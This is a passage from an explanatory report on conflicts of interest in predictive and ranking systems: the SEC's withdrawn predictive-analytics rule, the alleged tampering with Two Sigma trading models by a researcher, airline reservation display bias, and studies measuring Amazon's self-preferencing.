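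A robo-adviser's operator could run a simpler check, a *paired test*, by asking the predictor the same question twice, changing only the beneficiary's interest, and comparing the answers. If the software recommends 10 percent in cash while it has to meet a revenue target, but 2 percent for the same client once the firm removes the target, the skew is 8 percentage points. The operator can run this test in an afternoon because it controls the target, but the client sees only the 10 percent recommendation.

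The firm could then eliminate the conflict, for example by no longer earning money from the cash. Or it could neutralise the effect by still earning from the cash but basing the client's allocation only on her needs. Disclosing the revenue target and keeping the 10 percent would not have been enough if the target put the firm's interests ahead of the client's.

It is hard to say whether Schwab put its interests ahead of its clients' by keeping extra cash in their portfolios instead of charging a fee. An operator could argue that the extra cash only replaced a fee the client would otherwise have paid. A regulator could reply that the software was supposed to choose the best portfolio and had chosen a different one. Firms might have avoided the argument by charging an explicit fee, which would at least have made prices easier to compare.

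Finally, firms would have had to keep written records of how they evaluated each technology, what conflicts they found and how they dealt with them, and to review their procedures every year. A record of why the firm chose 10 percent could matter more than the software to an examiner investigating a cash allocation.

### The objections

The SEC voted 3–2 along party lines to release the proposal for public comment, according to NAPA, a trade association for retirement-plan advisers. The two Republican commissioners thought it was too broad and feared it would stifle innovation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, a group of trade associations called the proposal unnecessary and "fatally flawed" and asked the SEC to withdraw it.

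The complaint about breadth was partly right, because a rule aimed at artificial intelligence does not obviously need to cover spreadsheets. The SEC argued that a spreadsheet can also steer investors and that a narrower definition would soon go out of date. It added that firms would have to remove only the conflicts that put their own interests ahead of investors'. But a firm can't know which of its tools contain such conflicts until it has evaluated all of them, so much of the cost would have come from evaluating harmless tools. Peirce (2023), one of the two dissenting commissioners, accused the SEC of not caring whether firms could follow the rules in practice.

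Four Republican members of Congress objected that the new standard would apply whether or not a firm gave personalised recommendations. In *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal*, published by Rep. Wagner's office, they suggested that the SEC was using the attention around AI as a pretext to replace existing standards of conduct. They also argued that it should ask Congress for explicit authority if it wanted to regulate technology. The SEC said the rules would supplement the existing standards. It relied on the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which lets it prohibit or restrict certain conflicts of interest among brokers and advisers. No court ruled on whether the Act authorised the rules, because the SEC never adopted them.

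Peirce's deeper disagreement was about disclosure. Much of US securities law rests on the idea that informed investors can think for themselves, and she saw the proposal as a loss of faith in that idea. The brokerage Robinhood had similarly argued to the SEC in 2021 that conflicts are nothing new in finance and that investors can handle them once firms have adequately disclosed them.

Defenders of disclosure can point out that the SEC used existing law to obtain $187 million from Schwab, without any special rule for algorithms. Critics can reply that the settlement came more than seven years after the misleading statements began, and that existing law would probably have let Schwab keep the same allocation if it had described the cash accurately.

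Disclosure works better when the conflict stays the same. Schwab could have told each client in one sentence how much cash she would hold, who would profit from it and roughly what it would cost her a year. A user who knows the size of a bias can correct for it, as in the model of the biased adviser. An app that chooses every hour which customers get which alerts has no fixed number to disclose. The SEC's argument is therefore much more convincing for trading prompts than for cash in a robo-adviser, even though the robo-adviser was its main example of harm.

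In its proposal, the SEC considered a narrower alternative that would have applied the rules only to technology that brokers use in interactions that are not recommendations. That would have left robo-advisers under their existing duties and avoided most of the overlap that critics complained about. It would still have covered many of the prompts in trading apps, where the existing rules are weakest.

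### The withdrawal

On 12 June 2025, the SEC announced that it was withdrawing the proposal and did not intend to issue final rules. The withdrawal took effect on 17 June, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). To act on the subject again, the agency would have to publish a new proposal.

The SEC withdrew the proposed rule on predictive technology along with thirteen other proposals from the previous administration. The law firm Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) notes that most observers had already doubted that the SEC would adopt the fourteen. Another of them would have regulated how advisers outsource services, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025). The SEC did not single out the rule on predictive technology, so its decision gives little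 indication of which objections it found persuasive.

### The duties that remain

Several older sets of rules still apply to automated advice, and they differ in what a firm must do once it has a conflict:

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the firm must do about a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act fiduciary duty (US) | Investment advisers, including robo-advisers | Eliminate it, or disclose it fully and fairly |
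| Regulation Best Interest (US) | Brokers who make recommendations to retail customers | Disclose, mitigate or eliminate it, depending on the conflict |
| MiFID II (EU) | Investment firms, including brokers and advisers | Prevent or manage it, with disclosure as a last resort |
| Conflict rules and Consumer Duty (UK) | Financial firms that serve retail customers | Prevent or manage it, and act to deliver good outcomes |

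The fiduciary duty covers more conflicts than the withdrawn proposal would have. It applies to any interest that might incline an adviser, even subconsciously, to give advice that is not disinterested. But an adviser can usually satisfy the duty by disclosing the conflict and getting the client's consent. The duty also depends on firms having procedures that work. In November 2021, SEC staff reported that they had examined advisers that gave advice electronically and sent nearly all of them letters listing deficiencies. The most common problems included weak compliance policies and testing.

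Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. The duty covers recommendations made with predictive software as well as those from a human broker. Someone who picks her own investments in an app gets this protection only if the app recommends something. Robinhood told the SEC in 2021 that the regulation did not apply to its self-directed model, and several critics of trading apps agreed with that reading of the law.

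### The self-directed trader

Cielak illustrates the problem with a fictional software engineer, Margaret, who trades her own savings. Her app has learned that she tends to buy shares in small technology companies after big announcements. When shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fall 5 percent one morning, the app addresses her by name and urges her to buy before the chance disappears, showing a shrinking bar to suggest that time is running out.

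A message that names a customer and a share looks much like a recommendation. A list of the day's biggest movers in an app, or an alert that a price has dropped, can have a similar effect, but it is less clear that Regulation Best Interest covers these. State securities regulators asked the SEC in 2021 for guidance on when such prompts count as recommendations. A legal clinic at Pace University reported that many people it surveyed believed the prompts had influenced their decisions.

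State regulators can act against the most obvious techniques. Under a January 2024 settlement with Massachusetts, Robinhood had to stop using digital confetti, imitation scratch-off tickets and celebratory images tied to how often customers traded. Such an order works because an inspector can see these features on a screen, but it is much harder to detect a model that decides which customers receive an otherwise plain alert, and when.

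Cielak proposes making brokers disclose the main factors behind each prompt. He suggests identifying them with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. The calculation adds the factors one at a time, measures how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order.

Suppose an app's model gives Margaret a 10 percent chance of trading on an ordinary morning. A fall in Nvidia's price would by itself raise this to 30 percent, and her habit of buying technology shares would by itself raise it to 20 percent. Together they would raise it to 60 percent. The price fall adds 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Her habit adds 10 or 30 points, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full 50-point increase. With ten factors there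 are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so firms would have to approximate the values.

Margaret would then learn that the app had contacted her because of the price fall and her habits. This could help her notice that the app was exploiting a pattern in her behaviour, but it might not tell her that the broker earned more when she traded. If the broker had trained the model to raise revenue, revenue would be the model's goal rather than an input, so it would not appear among the factors. A useful notice would also have to state the goal.

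Cielak recognises that disclosures can become fine print nobody reads, and that firms will resist revealing trade secrets. Small firms might also struggle with the cost, as they would have under the SEC's proposal. His plan is less intrusive than that proposal because it leaves the prompts in place, but this also means it protects only customers who read the notice and act on it.

### Europe, Britain and general chatbots

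European law relies less on disclosure. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to identify conflicts and prevent or manage them. Firms may rely on disclosure only when their other measures cannot reliably protect the client. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reminded firms in 2024 that their duty to act in clients' best interests still applies when they use AI. The EU has also banned brokers from accepting payment for sending orders to a particular trading firm, with the last national exemptions due to end in June 2026. The ban removes one reason a European app might have to encourage Margaret to trade, though a broker that charges a commission on each trade would still have another.

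The UK kept similar conflict rules after it left the EU. Since 2023, its Consumer Duty has also required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty covers how a firm designs its products and communicates with customers, so it can apply to a trading app that gives no advice. The duty is closer to the SEC's proposal than Regulation Best Interest is, although it has no special procedure for testing algorithms.

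All these rules apply only if the operator is a financial firm. The Mills Review, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched in 2026 to study how AI could change retail financial services, has to address general-purpose chatbots that fall outside the regulator's remit. A bank whose chatbot answers customers' questions about their savings must comply with the Consumer Duty, but a customer who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question may get a similar answer without that protection.

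## A researcher who altered a hedge fund's prediction models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, apparently did not know what its own software was doing, unlike Citadel, FXCM and Schwab. US prosecutors allege that one of its researchers secretly changed its trading models because models that looked more valuable earned him a larger bonus. The changes began in November 2021, and the firm did not find them until August 2023.

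Two Sigma runs hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and manages separate accounts for large clients. Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars* reports that it now manages about $85 billion. Its researchers, whom the firm calls modelers, build programs that look for patterns in prices and other data to help predict how markets will move. The firm then trades for its clients based on these forecasts. Two Sigma therefore both operated and used these predictors, while most of the gains and losses went to its clients.

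### Removing what other models already predict

A fund with many models has to combine their forecasts, and several of those forecasts may be based on the same pattern. One model might learn that shares rise after a company reports good profits, and another that shares rise after analysts raise their estimates. Analysts often raise their estimates because of the good profits, so if the fund counts both forecasts in full, it buys too much.

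Two Sigma dealt with this through *decorrelation*, which removes from a model's forecast whatever the firm's other models already predict. Numbers called decorrelation parameters control how much it removes. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* quotes the SEC's explanation that without this step the firm could have bought or sold more or less of a security than it intended.

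Two Sigma keeps its own formula private, but a textbook version is short:

*contribution = new forecast − β × existing forecast*

Here β is the amount by which the new forecast typically rises when the existing one rises by one unit. With the right β, the remainder is uncorrelated with the existing model, so it contains only what the new model adds.

In a toy example, an existing model forecasts that a share will rise by 8 cents. A new model forecasts 10 cents, but 8 of those come from the same pattern, so β is 1 and the new model contributes 2 cents. If someone changes β to 0, the new model contributes all 10. Suppose the fund adds up the contributions and buys 1,000 shares for each cent of expected gain:

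| | Properly adjusted (β = 1) | Altered (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model's contribution | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| New model's contribution | 2 cents | 10 cents |
| Combined forecast | 10 cents | 18 cents |
| Shares bought | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Profit if the share rises 10 cents | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Part of that profit credited to the new model | $200 | $1,000 |
| Loss if the share falls 10 cents | $1,000 | $1,800 |

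The new model now looks five times as valuable, and a firm that pays researchers by their models' results would pay its designer accordingly. The fund does earn the extra $800 when the share rises, but it could have earned the same amount by doubling its bet on the old model, a risk it had decided not to take.

Making the same bet twice is riskier than making two unrelated bets of the same size. If two unrelated bets each typically gain or lose $1 million in a day, together they typically gain or lose about $1.4 million, because a gain on one often offsets a loss on the other. Two copies of one bet typically gain or lose $2 million, so the fund takes on about 40 percent more risk for the same expected profit.

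### The allegations against Jian Wu

Jian Wu joined Two Sigma in 2018 and became a senior vice president. In September 2025, the SEC announced a civil suit against him (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The agency alleges that he manipulated at least fourteen models he had created or helped create. He had told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them "effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models".

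Prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu covertly changed his models' parameters after the models had gone through the firm's approval process and been released. Prosecutors also allege that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform in use. The announcement does not include details of what was wrong with the data. Testing a model on the same data used to build it is one well-known way to get a flattering result.

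Wu received $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021, by his own account in a court filing described in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). His pay for 2022 rose to about $23.5 million, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). He would presumably have earned some of that without the alleged fraud. If he had otherwise received $4 million, close to his 2020 pay, the changes to the models would have been worth roughly $19.5 million to him.

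When the firm discovered the scheme, prosecutors say, Wu made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma suspended him in August 2023 and fired him in 2024. The indictment charges him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors also want to seize his Manhattan apartment. The SEC is asking the court to fine him, make him give up his gains and bar him from working for an investment adviser.

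Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the indictment. News outlets appear to have reported no arrest, plea or judgment by early October 2026, so no court has tested the allegations.

### Who gained and who lost

The changes cost some client funds and accounts at least $165 million, about seven times what Wu was paid for 2022. Two Sigma later repaid the money. Wu did not receive what the clients lost, whereas in FXCM's case customers' losses on a trade went to the other side of that trade. He needed only to make his models look better, and the firm's oversized bets were a side effect.

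The SEC found that some other funds and separately managed accounts did more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have, Global Trading reports. Two Sigma had given its investors similar figures in 2023. According to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, funds where employees invest alongside outsiders gained $450 million, while clients bore most of the $170 million in losses.

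Levine (2023), in *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator*, pointed out that the $450 million some investors gained from the changes was more than the $170 million others lost. Overall, Two Sigma's investors were $280 million richer. But the gains went to different investors, so they did not make up for anyone's losses. The profit also doesn't show that the changes were sound, because a doubled bet that pays off one year can lose just as much the next. For almost two years, the funds followed a different strategy from the one they had promised their investors.

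According to the charges, Wu wanted a bigger bonus. Someone who saw only the trading results might instead have suspected the firm of favouring its own staff, because funds that held employees' money had gained and outside clients had lost. But outsiders also held shares in the funds that gained, and the split may simply reflect which funds relied most on which models. In the share-price app, an investigator could identify the beneficiary by checking whose interest the errors followed. Here the trading results would have misled her, because the money went to Wu through the payroll.

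### How a researcher could change an approved model

Two Sigma kept the code of its live models in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. As the models' parameters grew in number, researchers began to store them in a separate database, celFS, and the code in the Jar read them from there. Researchers and various other staff could edit celFS freely, so they could change how a model behaved without touching its approved code.

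Employees warned senior managers about this in early 2019. Several people, including one of the founders, proposed solutions, but they could not agree on one. By January 2022, Wu had allegedly begun making changes. That month, a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this" and that efforts to restrict access were under way.

A feud between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, may have contributed to the delay. The two had to agree on most decisions. Overdeck ran the modelers and Siegel ran the engineers, and during the pandemic the two teams argued over bonuses and hiring. Locking the database would have shifted power from one founder's team to the other's. In March 2023 the firm told regulators that the founders' disagreements were hampering important research and engineering projects. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher, WSJ Says*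 reported that the SEC was looking into the rift as well as the tampering.

Still, the link between the feud and the database is only an inference. Firms whose founders get on well also put off repairs that would inconvenience their best-paid staff, especially when nothing has gone wrong yet.

In June 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. The firm reversed the changes before the market opened, then allowed only certain engineers to change parameters directly. Anyone else had to submit a written request, or ticket.

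The restriction did not stop Wu. The SEC found that he submitted tickets for some of his changes because he knew that they "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". Two Sigma found the alterations only when it started to monitor the database in August 2023, fourteen months after the new rule.

The SEC credits the monitoring with uncovering Wu's changes, while West Side Spirit links his downfall to a social media post. In January 2023 an anonymous post on a Chinese site showed a researcher's pay jumping to $23.5 million, and industry insiders guessed that the poster worked at Two Sigma. The post may have drawn attention to Wu, but the altered models stayed in use for another seven months.

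### What a useful review would have checked

The ticket system was a form of *change control*, a procedure in which someone other than the author must approve a change to a working system before it takes effect. Many software companies use it to prevent accidents. It would probably have stopped the employee who accidentally overwrote the parameters in June 2022, because that employee would not have requested approval for a change they didn't intend.

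A deliberate change is harder to catch because the person requesting it can give a plausible reason. Suppose a researcher submits a ticket to change β from 1 to 0 and says he re-estimated it on recent data. An engineer can confirm that the new number is in the right format and won't crash the system, but she may not know whether 0 is a sensible value. The researcher understands the model best, but his bonus depends on it.

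She could find out by running the model on last month's data with each setting and comparing the results with the firm's other models. She wouldn't need a theory about the researcher's motives. In the toy example, the new model's contribution would rise from 2 cents to 10, and almost all of the increase would duplicate an existing forecast. This check is similar to a paired test, but it compares two versions of the model instead of two versions of the beneficiary's interest.

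Reviewing tickets doesn't catch changes made without a ticket. To catch those, the firm could have computed a fingerprint of each approved set of parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number, and compared it every morning with a fingerprint of the parameters in use. This check would have caught a direct edit to the database within a day. It would have missed the changes Wu made by ticket, because the firm had approved those parameters. Two Sigma therefore needed to review tickets and compare fingerprints, but it did neither for most of the period.

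Such reviews take time. A firm with many models may update parameters constantly, and most updates are routine. Two Sigma could have limited the work by rerunning only models whose parameters affected their overlap with other models, or models whose measured value had risen sharply. It could also have held back part of a researcher's bonus until someone else had confirmed that his models still did what the firm had approved.

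### Two Sigma's own settlement

Two Sigma was the victim of the alleged fraud, but in January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that the firm had breached its fiduciary duty by failing to reasonably address weaknesses it knew about. The agency also found that Two Sigma had lacked adequate written policies and had failed to supervise its staff.

The firm's costs came to about $255 million:

| Payment | Amount |
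|---|---|
| Penalty paid by Two Sigma Investments | $45 million |
| Penalty paid by Two Sigma Advisers | $45 million |
| Repayments to the funds and accounts that lost money | $165 million |

The firm made the repayments voluntarily during the investigation. It accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It said it had reported the problem itself in 2023, promptly compensated clients and improved its oversight.

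The penalties also covered a violation unrelated to Wu. Between 2019 and 2024, Two Sigma asked departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, and those who refused risked losing payments and benefits. An SEC rule prohibits discouraging whistleblowers in this way. Employees had spotted the database problem years before the firm fixed it, and any who had reported it to the SEC would have had to lie when they left or risk losing that money.

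The SEC charged Two Sigma with leaving its models open to tampering, whereas in the Schwab case it objected to what the firm had told its clients about a conflict. Two Sigma could not have disclosed Wu's changes because it did not know about them. The fiduciary duty can therefore require an adviser to protect its predictors as well as to be honest about them. *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, a commentary on the order by the law firm Carlton Fields, treats the case as a warning to any adviser whose employees can access the models behind its investment decisions.

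### Wu's defence

Wu denies responsibility for the losses. In December 2023 he asked a New York court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had talked about him to investors and journalists, so that he could sue those employees for defamation. He said in the filing that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. His lawyer wrote that Two Sigma had "no policy or practice" covering the changes Wu made, and blamed any losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. The court closed the case in March 2024.

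The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support part of this. The firm lacked written policies, and other researchers had also altered the effect of official parameters. If Wu had merely adjusted his models openly, as his colleagues did, it would be hard to call that fraud.

But the defence is weaker for the period after June 2022, when the firm required written requests. It also doesn't address the most serious allegations: that Wu told the firm his models were unique when he had made them copy others, tested them on misleading data and tried to cover his tracks. Weak controls at a firm don't give its employees permission to exploit them. If prosecutors can prove the cover-up, that would suggest Wu did not regard the changes as normal practice. If they can't, the case will depend more on what he told the firm about his models.

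### When the operator is deceived too

Schwab's skew was part of the design, because the firm chose the cash target with its own revenue in mind. Two Sigma's design was sound, and the alleged skew came from differences between the models it had approved and the ones it was running. An examiner who asked for the design documents would have received accurate descriptions of the models as approved, without the later changes.

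The SEC's withdrawn proposal would have required firms to look for conflicts between their own interests and their investors'. Two Sigma could have done so and correctly concluded that it wanted accurate forecasts as much as its clients did. The review would have helped only if it had also covered how the firm paid its researchers and what they could change.

The altered forecasts also remained plausible. The firm noticed the accident in June 2022 and reversed it before trading began, but a model that copies good models makes good predictions, so it is harder to notice. A manager who checked whether Wu's models could forecast prices would have found that they could, and the better the firm's other models were, the better his would have looked. The fault appeared only in a comparison between models, which is one reason researchers who audit AI models for a concealed goal cannot rely on good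 test scores.

Two Sigma could make that comparison because it owned the code, the parameters, the approved versions and the forecasts of every other model. It also had a strong financial reason to keep its models accurate, yet it took 21 months to find the changes. Its clients could see only their returns, which had improved for many of them.

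## Marketplaces that rank their own goods: airline reservation screens and Amazon

Two Sigma's clients could not see the forecasts that Wu had allegedly altered, whereas everyone can see a marketplace's ranking, including the sellers near the bottom. But those sellers can't tell from the ranking whether the owner's product deserves to be first.

A ranking is also a kind of prediction, because a platform that lists one product above another in effect predicts that the shopper will prefer the higher one. If the platform ranks its own products above rivals' for reasons other than their value to the buyer, it is *self-preferencing*. US regulators faced this problem long before online shopping, when airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights.

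### SABRE and the first screen

American Airlines and IBM agreed in 1957 to develop a reservation system called SABRE, and an experimental version went online in 1960, according to the encyclopedia article *Sabre (travel reservation system)*. In 1976 American began installing SABRE terminals in travel agencies, which agents could also use to book other airlines' flights. An agent typed in a route and a time, and the terminal listed the available flights one screen at a time.

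Agents rarely looked far down the list. American's own research found that they chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92 percent of the time. Airlines whose flights appeared only on later screens competed for the remaining 8 percent of bookings.

A rival airline could hardly leave SABRE. The US Department of Transportation later explained that each agency relied mainly on one system, so an airline needed to appear in every system whose agencies it wanted to reach. The systems therefore did not need to compete for airlines.

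SABRE ranked flights by factors such as closeness to the requested departure time, journey length and whether the passenger had to change planes. American could favor its own flights by changing the weight of each factor. Before 1984, airline-owned systems displayed their owners' flights first, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The teaching case *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* adds that an owner could do this even when a rival had a lower fare or a more direct route, and could charge other airlines for better placement.

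The table below uses invented numbers to show how penalties can reorder a screen. A traveller wants to leave at 9:00. Each flight's score is the number of minutes between 9:00 and its departure, plus the journey time in minutes, and the flight with the lowest score is listed first.

| Flight | No penalty | 90 minutes added for any airline except American | 60 minutes added for changing airlines |
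|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's nonstop, leaves 9:10, takes 2 hours | 130 (1st) | 220 (3rd) | 130 (1st) |
| Connection on two small airlines, leaves 9:00, takes 3 hours | 180 (2nd) | 270 (4th) | 240 (4th) |
| American's nonstop, leaves 10:00, takes 2 hours 10 minutes | 190 (3rd) | 190 (1st) | 190 (2nd) |
| American's connection, leaves 9:20, takes 3 hours 10 minutes | 210 (4th) | 210 (2nd) | 210 (3rd) |

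The 90-minute penalty puts American's flights on the first two lines. A traveller whose agent books the first flight on the list now arrives at 12:10 instead of 11:10.

The 60-minute penalty for changing airlines isn't specific to American, but it moves both of American's flights up a line. A large airline can carry passengers through its hub on its own planes, while small airlines often have to hand them over to each other. Some penalty is fair, because travellers have reasons to dislike changing airlines, such as lost baggage. But if they would accept only five extra minutes of travel to avoid the change, the other 55 minutes of the penalty are a skew, and the small airlines' connection should score 185 and stay second.

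American's staff also interfered with which fares appeared on SABRE. They reportedly once withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where the two airlines competed, so an agent comparing prices would not have known the cheaper fares existed.

American's president, Bob Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the preferential display of American's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". American had paid for a system that its rivals now used to sell tickets, so it had reason to want a return. That justifies charging rivals a fee for each booking, but not giving a worse flight to a traveller who thought the agent was looking for the best one.

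### The 1984 rules and what they missed

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, banned the systems from using an airline's identity to order flights. The systems had to apply the same criteria to every airline and disclose the criteria and their weights to any airline or agent that asked. They also could not charge some airlines more than others for the same service. United, which owned the rival system Apollo, challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985. The Department of Transportation, which took over from the Board, readopted the rules with some changes in 1992.

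The ban on using an airline's identity would have removed the 90-minute penalty in the table but not the 60-minute one. In the Federal Register (1997), the department acknowledged that its rules did not prohibit every unfair display and said that more regulation was now needed. It had proposed that each system offer at least one display that gave no preference to connections on a single airline. Another proposed rule required displays to be rationally related to consumers' preferences, which comes close to requiring an honest prediction.

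Owners kept other advantages that were less visible on screen. GAO reported that agents might find it easier and more reliable to get information and book on the airline that hosted the system. The owners of SABRE and Apollo, which together had 71 percent of the market in 1988, replied that the remaining differences hardly affected bookings and that they were working to remove them. The Department of Transportation (1988) also studied the "halo effect", the extra revenue an airline earned from agents who used its system. An agent might favour American out of habit or familiarity even when the list was fair, so the halo effect alone doesn't prove that a ranking is skewed.

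Most of the US rules expired on 31 January 2004. The department kept the ban on display bias for another six months to give the industry time to adjust. American had spun off SABRE in 2000, which removed SABRE's original reason to favour American's flights. However, a system without an airline owner can still sell better placement.

### How Amazon chooses a seller

Amazon sells goods itself and also runs a marketplace for other sellers. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon combines their offers into one listing and makes one seller the default. The box with the buttons for buying from that seller is called the *Buy Box*, though Amazon now calls it the Featured Offer. The default seller gets between 80 and 90 percent of the product's sales, according to industry estimates collected in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023).

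Amazon keeps the formula secret but tells sellers that it considers price, fast and free shipping, customer service and how reliably they keep the item in stock. These are reasonable inputs for predicting which offer a shopper would choose, but they can favour Amazon even if the formula ignores who the seller is. Amazon runs its own warehouses and charges other sellers to use them. If the formula gives delivery from those warehouses more weight than shoppers do, Amazon gains as a retailer and earns fees from sellers who sign up to improve their chances.

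*Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) examined Buy Boxes won by Amazon and merchants with special ties to it. In the US and India, a cheaper offer was available in 25 percent of these cases. This doesn't establish a skew, as the researchers acknowledge, because a shopper may prefer to pay 50 cents more to get a parcel tomorrow instead of next week. An auditor would have to know how much shoppers will typically pay for speed, just as an airline regulator would have to know how many minutes travellers will typically give up to avoid changing airlines.

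Amazon's search results rank different products against one another, and here its profit margin could matter too. Suppose a shopper searches for a charging cable:

| | Outside seller's cable | Amazon's own cable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shopper buys it if it comes first | 10% | 8% |
| Amazon's earnings from a sale | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Amazon's expected earnings from showing it first | 15 cents | 24 cents |

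Suppose a shopper is more likely to buy an outside seller's cable, but Amazon would earn more by listing its own first. Software that ranks products by how likely the shopper is to buy them would put the outside seller's cable at the top. If the software instead maximises Amazon's earnings, it would put Amazon's cable there, even if it has no data on which company made each one. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon had changed its search algorithm to favour more profitable products by adding variables that stood in for profit. Amazon denied that it ranked results by profitability.

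### Comparing similar products

The simplest test is to compare where Amazon ranks its own products with where it ranks similar ones from other companies. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, did this using a browser extension that recorded what 184 frequent US shoppers saw on Amazon. It captured about 228,000 results from 3,019 searches. Within the same search, Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, appeared about six places higher than other products.

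Some of that gap was probably deserved, since Amazon's brands were cheaper and had more reviews. Adjusting for price, ratings, delivery, availability and how well the product matched the search reduced the gap to 3.84 places. Sponsored products appeared 6.55 places higher than similar unsponsored ones. Well-known outside brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage, so a general preference for familiar names does not seem to explain the result. But the researchers did not have Amazon's data on how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, so they could not adjust for it.

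Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no self-preferencing in more than a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. In one study, they followed products whose Buy Box passed back and forth between Amazon and other sellers, and checked whether a product became more visible in search while Amazon was the default seller. This happened in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where Amazon's advantage was 4.9 percent. In the other study, they compared Amazon Basics with similar private-label products and found that Amazon's were 46 to 50 percent less visible.

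Farronato and colleagues recorded where products ranked in real people's searches, whose results Amazon may personalise. Jürgensmeier and Skiera instead used anonymous searches and added up each product's visibility across the whole site, giving more weight to popular search terms and prominent positions. An Amazon cable could rank too high for "usb cable" and still have low total visibility if it appears in few other searches.

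Their first study may also have adjusted for too much. It treated a product's sales rank as a legitimate reason for visibility, but if Amazon had previously pushed the product up the results, its sales would have risen, and adjusting for them would hide part of the push. But the study compares each product with itself, so it avoids the problem that Amazon's brands may appeal to shoppers in unmeasured ways.

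Jürgensmeier and Skiera also surveyed 300 British shoppers. 78 percent believed Amazon favours the products it sells, but 74 percent said proof of this would not change how much they buy there. Even the shoppers who suspected favouritism had no way to know which products were ranked too high, or by how many places.

### Comparing how well the products sell

An unbiased prediction should be equally accurate for a platform's own products and everyone else's. If the platform ranks books by expected sales, two books shown in the same position at the same price should sell about equally well on average. If the platform's own books consistently sell less, it has been placing them too high.

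Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, applied this test to Kindle Daily Deals, a page where Amazon promotes about 50 ebooks a day, including some it publishes itself. Over 76 days in 2022, Amazon's titles had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for other publishers' titles. At the same position, and after adjusting for price, Amazon's titles sold 50 percent fewer copies than the others.

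This is much stronger evidence of a skew than a high rank alone, because hidden appeal should have shown up in the sales. The main weakness is that the researchers had to use sales estimates based on Amazon's bestseller rankings, and those estimates may not separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Almost all of Amazon's own titles are available there, but only some of the others are. If the estimates missed many loans, Amazon's titles were more popular than they looked.

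Reimers and Waldfogel also calculated that any Amazon title in second place or lower should have been last. That estimate looks less reliable than the 50 percent figure, because a book's underlying sales fell by only about 12 percent each time its position number doubled. Even a modest error in the sales estimates would therefore move a book many places.

They then compared the two tests on simulated markets in which they knew the true bias. The sales test was right 98 percent of the time, and the comparison of similar products 78 percent. When there was no bias, the comparison of similar products gave the correct result only 13 percent of the time, because qualities that the platform could see and the researcher could not were counted as favouritism. So the 3.84-place gap that Farronato and colleagues found is suggestive, but cannot by itself show that Amazon's ranking was skewed.

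### What happened in October 2023

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, avoided the problem of hidden qualities by looking for sudden changes in search rank. Shoppers' opinion of Amazon's batteries is unlikely to shift in a few weeks, so if the batteries drop in the results within that time while other brands keep their positions, Amazon has probably changed how it treats them.

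He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024 and collected more than eight million listings. At first, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than other products with similar characteristics. In October 2023 the advantage fell to about 20 places. Other common brands, including Anker, Logitech and Samsung, kept roughly the same positions relative to the rest.

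Only about a quarter of the drop came from Amazon ranking the same products lower. The rest came from changes in which of its products appeared in the first three pages of results. Amazon had been closing some of its brands, but Waldfogel found that products it still sold became less likely to appear there.

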